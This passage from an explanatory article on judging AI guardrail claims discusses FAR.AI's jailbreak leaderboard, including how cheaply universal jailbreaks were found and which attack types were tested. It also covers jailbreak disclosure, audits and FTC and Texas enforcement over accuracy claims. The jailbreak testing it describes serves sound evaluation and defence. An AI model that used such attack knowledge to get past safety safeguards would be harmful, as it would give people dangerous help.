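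The cost gap between $58 and $14,000 is larger than the attack counts alone can establish. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks means a true rate of at most about 0.3%, or one in 333 attacks. Grok's rate was about one in 16. The counts therefore imply that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were at least 21 times as hard to break as Grok, while the dollar figures imply at least 240 times. The rest of the gap must come from other parts of the estimate, such as the price of each attempt or the correction for attacks that resemble one another. Timm and colleagues say that other ways of calculating the cost change the amounts but not the ranking, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar figures.

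The testers left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which they describe as more expensive but particularly effective against well-defended models. The two zeros therefore don't show how those models would do against such attacks. The testers also graded whether replies were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. The results include no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would tie for first place. A buyer would need a separate test to find out how much Fable 5's and GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards hinder ordinary chemistry students.

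The test conditions differed slightly between models. Gemini's replies were capped at 8,192 tokens, and those of the two strongest models at 128,000. This probably made little difference, because fewer than 0.1% of replies showed signs of being cut off. In the first round, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also used medium reasoning, while Grok and Gemini used high. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this slightly disadvantaged the two models that came out ahead.

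FAR.AI can oversell a result just as a vendor can. Its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough to find an attack that drew harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". The full report supports a much weaker claim, that $58 buys an attack that is universal in at least one field. Most of the random attacks worked in only one field, and even expert guidance produced no universal attack on Grok 4.5 in biology.

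### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

Along with the results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily found combination of the listed techniques can reliably get specific help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues argue that developers can meet the standard with publicly described defences that competitors already use. They say a model that fails it lacks state-of-the-art protection, though meeting it doesn't make a model secure.

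This one-way reading suits a test with a fixed list of attacks. A buyer can rule out a product that fails. But the word "reliably" is open to interpretation. If it means 75%, as in the leaderboard, a model could pass even though an attack works on it 70% of the time, and that attack would be almost as useful to someone who wanted help with a weapon as one that met the threshold.

FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. But it would help most guardrail customers with only a small part of their buying decision. The test covers the whole system through its programming interface, so it can't separate what the filters stopped from what the model refused. It also wouldn't help a shop that wants to stop its chatbot from inventing refund policies.

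The public version of the report leaves out details that could help attackers. Governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can ask for the full text, and the companies saw it before publication so they could correct factual errors. This is a sensible compromise, but most readers still have to trust FAR.AI's labels, just as they have to trust a company's.

### What happens when an outsider finds a flaw

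FAR.AI is an established organisation with contacts at the companies it tests, but an independent researcher who discovers a jailbreak may have none. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that such researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies, although companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. They want a reporting system similar to the one the cybersecurity industry built decades ago. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he stands to benefit directly if testers are treated better, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

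Legal protection matters to outside testers because a good test looks like an attack. A researcher who sends hundreds of requests for help with malware may break the terms of service, lose the account halfway through and worry about a lawsuit. Researchers with a legal department or a contract with the company are the most likely to carry on, but a contract may limit what they can publish. More people would be able to test if the company promised in writing not to suspend or sue anyone who follows agreed rules. Those rules could limit what testers do with harmful replies and require them to give the company time to fix problems before they publish.

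The argument against promising to protect researchers is that a real attacker could claim to be one. Requiring researchers to register would prevent some of this, and the promise needn't cover anyone who uses or spreads the harmful material. A company could also reasonably refuse to protect tests that put other customers' data at risk.

Some companies have set up their own reporting channels. Anthropic accepts reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service for collecting reports of security flaws. It also points out that there is no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak is. Without one, a company can call a finding trivial while a researcher calls it alarming, and readers can't tell who is right.

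Reports of individual flaws can't replace a measured failure rate. Ten reported jailbreaks could mean that a guardrail is weak or that many skilled people were looking for flaws. But they do show that a claim such as "blocks all known attacks" is false, which an average score on a test set may hide.

### Auditing a process or testing a product

Companies sometimes answer questions about accuracy with a certificate. Many certificates come from a process audit, in which an outsider checks how the company works. An auditor might check whether two people label each test item, whether someone approves changes to the threshold, and whether the company keeps records of failures. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, is a common basis for these audits. A product test, by contrast, sends the product prompts and counts the errors.

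A company can pass a process audit and do badly on a product test. Suppose a bank's guardrail misses 40% of requests for forbidden investment advice. If the bank measured that rate, recorded it, and had a manager sign off on the risk, it may still pass the audit. A small company with no written procedures can also build an excellent filter. But a product test describes one version on one day, while a process audit gives some idea of whether the company would notice if the next version were worse.

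In the white paper for its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons tries to connect benchmark results to the records and decisions involved in ISO/IEC 42001, and specifies a minimum set of material for auditors.

An auditor could also check a published claim directly, which is closer to what a financial auditor does with accounts. Suppose a company says its guardrail caught 1,900 of 2,000 harmful prompts. The auditor picks 200 of them at random, has new people label them, and runs them through the version of the guardrail customers use. If 12 results differ from the company's records, the auditor can estimate that about 3.5% to 10% of all 2,000 results would differ. This check costs much less than building a new test, but it wouldn't show whether the prompts were a fair choice, so the auditor should write some new ones too.

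European rules push developers of the largest models towards outside scrutiny, but they contain little about the accuracy of a separate filter. McCaslin and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes tests for dangerous capabilities. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a way to collect test results for the code, and cites FAR.AI's report. The code's heaviest duties concern general-purpose models that could cause harm on a very large scale. They would not normally cover a firm that sells a small prompt-injection classifier, and if the firm advertised 99% accuracy, advertising law would be more likely to apply.

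### Workado's 98%

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims about any product, and it has already done so over a classifier's accuracy. Workado sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The tool sorted text into two classes, much as a guardrail does. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company claimed more than 98% accuracy across all types of AI-generated text. The FTC alleged that Workado's model had learned to classify only academic writing, whereas its customers submitted marketing material. The tool was right about 53% of the time on non-academic AI-generated text.

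Guardrail makers can easily make the same mistake. In Mozilla.ai's test, the detector Sentinel did well on emails but missed nearly all the attacks in tables. A company that advertised the email result as its accuracy on "documents" would be making a claim much like Workado's.

In the FTC's announcement of the proposed order, one of its directors said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". That may be unfair to Workado. The FTC's wording suggests that the 53% covers only AI-written texts, which would make it the tool's recall. A coin toss would also mislabel half of all human-written texts as AI. If the tool mislabeled only 2% of them, it would be much better than a coin toss, although still far from 98% accurate. Readers therefore need both error rates to judge the tool, even when the figure comes from a regulator.

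The Commission approved the final order on August 28, 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. The order forbids Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. According to the FTC's analysis, the evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness. Workado must also keep the evidence, notify customers and send compliance reports to the FTC.

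The proposed order also required Workado to post a description of its evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. The FTC's announcement of the final order lists the other duties but not this one, so it is unclear whether the final order kept it. It would be a good rule for guardrail makers, because buyers could see the evidence while reading the claim.

The order doesn't set a minimum number of test items or specify who must run the test. On a sensible reading, "quantity" would mean enough independent items for a narrow interval, "quality" would mean sound labels and data that resemble what customers submit, and "timeliness" would mean a test of the version on sale. The law firm Crowell & Moring takes a similar view in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), saying that the standards for such evidence are still developing and will probably require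 information about how the company trained and tested its model.

The case settled without a trial, so no court decided what counts as enough evidence for an AI accuracy claim, and the order binds only Workado. Still, a guardrail maker that advertises an accuracy percentage should expect the FTC to ask for the test results that support it.

### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

The Texas Attorney General reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI tools write documentation for hospitals. According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is also 0.001%. The Attorney General called the figures "likely inaccurate" and said they might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it believed its error rate was correct. It signed an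 assurance of voluntary compliance, and it said the settlement involved no money.

To support the figure by the rule of three, a company would have to check about 300,000 independent documents and find no severe errors. If a clinician spent five minutes on each, the work would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years for one person working full time. If clinicians overlooked a fifth of the severe errors, the company would need 375,000 documents.

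An LLM judge would be quicker, but people would still have to check its results. Even if it wrongly flagged only one good document in 1,000, it would raise about 300 false alarms in 300,000 documents, and people would have to read them all. They would also have to read a large sample of unflagged documents to find what the judge had missed.

The meaning of an error rate also depends on its unit. If the rate were one severe error per 100,000 sentences and each document had 20 sentences, about one document in 5,000 would contain such an error. A hospital that wrote 1,000 documents a day would then see one about every five days, instead of every hundred days if the rate were per document. Companies that advertise very low error rates should therefore say what they counted, how they looked for errors and how many documents they checked.

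### Cost, secrecy and who pays the auditor

A small guardrail maker may have little money for outside checks, but how much they cost depends on the question. Ji and colleagues spent less than $20 running their test of auto mode, while FAR.AI needed two specialist firms to review its requests and five people to label replies. Human judgement is usually the expensive part. Makers and buyers could share that cost by using one labelled test for several products, as long as the labelling policy suits all of them. Publishing counts, settings and the number of versions tried costs almost nothing, since the company already has them.

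Companies have good reason to keep working attacks and customers' messages secret, but few attackers would gain anything from knowing how many harmless prompts a filter blocked or who paid for the test. For details that are dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company show them to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in its report. Readers then have to trust the outside body, but they no longer have to rely on the company's word alone.

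An auditor who depends on a company for repeat business has a reason to test its products gently. Anthropic, for example, paid Trajectory Labs for the auto mode test in which no attack succeeded. Nothing suggests that the firm cheated, but readers can't rule out that a tougher firm would have chosen harder attacks. Paying auditors a fixed fee and giving them the right to publish any result would reduce this pressure. It would help more if someone other than the maker picked the auditor. A group of large customers could do this and split the bill, or a public body could assign auditors from a list.

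Test results can also become outdated within weeks. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 in the week of June 29 and Grok 4.5 two weeks later. It found no universal jailbreaks in biology for the newer version, compared with ten found by expert-guided attacks on the older one, but at least as many as before in every other field. A buyer who relied on the June results would have overestimated the newer version's vulnerability in biology and underestimated it in at least one other field. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as new models come out, which is expensive but probably the only way to keep a ranking useful.

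NIST has started a voluntary programme that may help with the problem of developers tuning their products to known tests. It tests models on data they haven't seen and that isn't meant for training, according to Defense One (2026). For now it covers image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so guardrail makers can't use it yet. Meanwhile, they can publish a date and version number with every figure, and remove the figure once the product has changed too much for the test to describe it. Doing so would also fit the FTC's demand for timely evidence.
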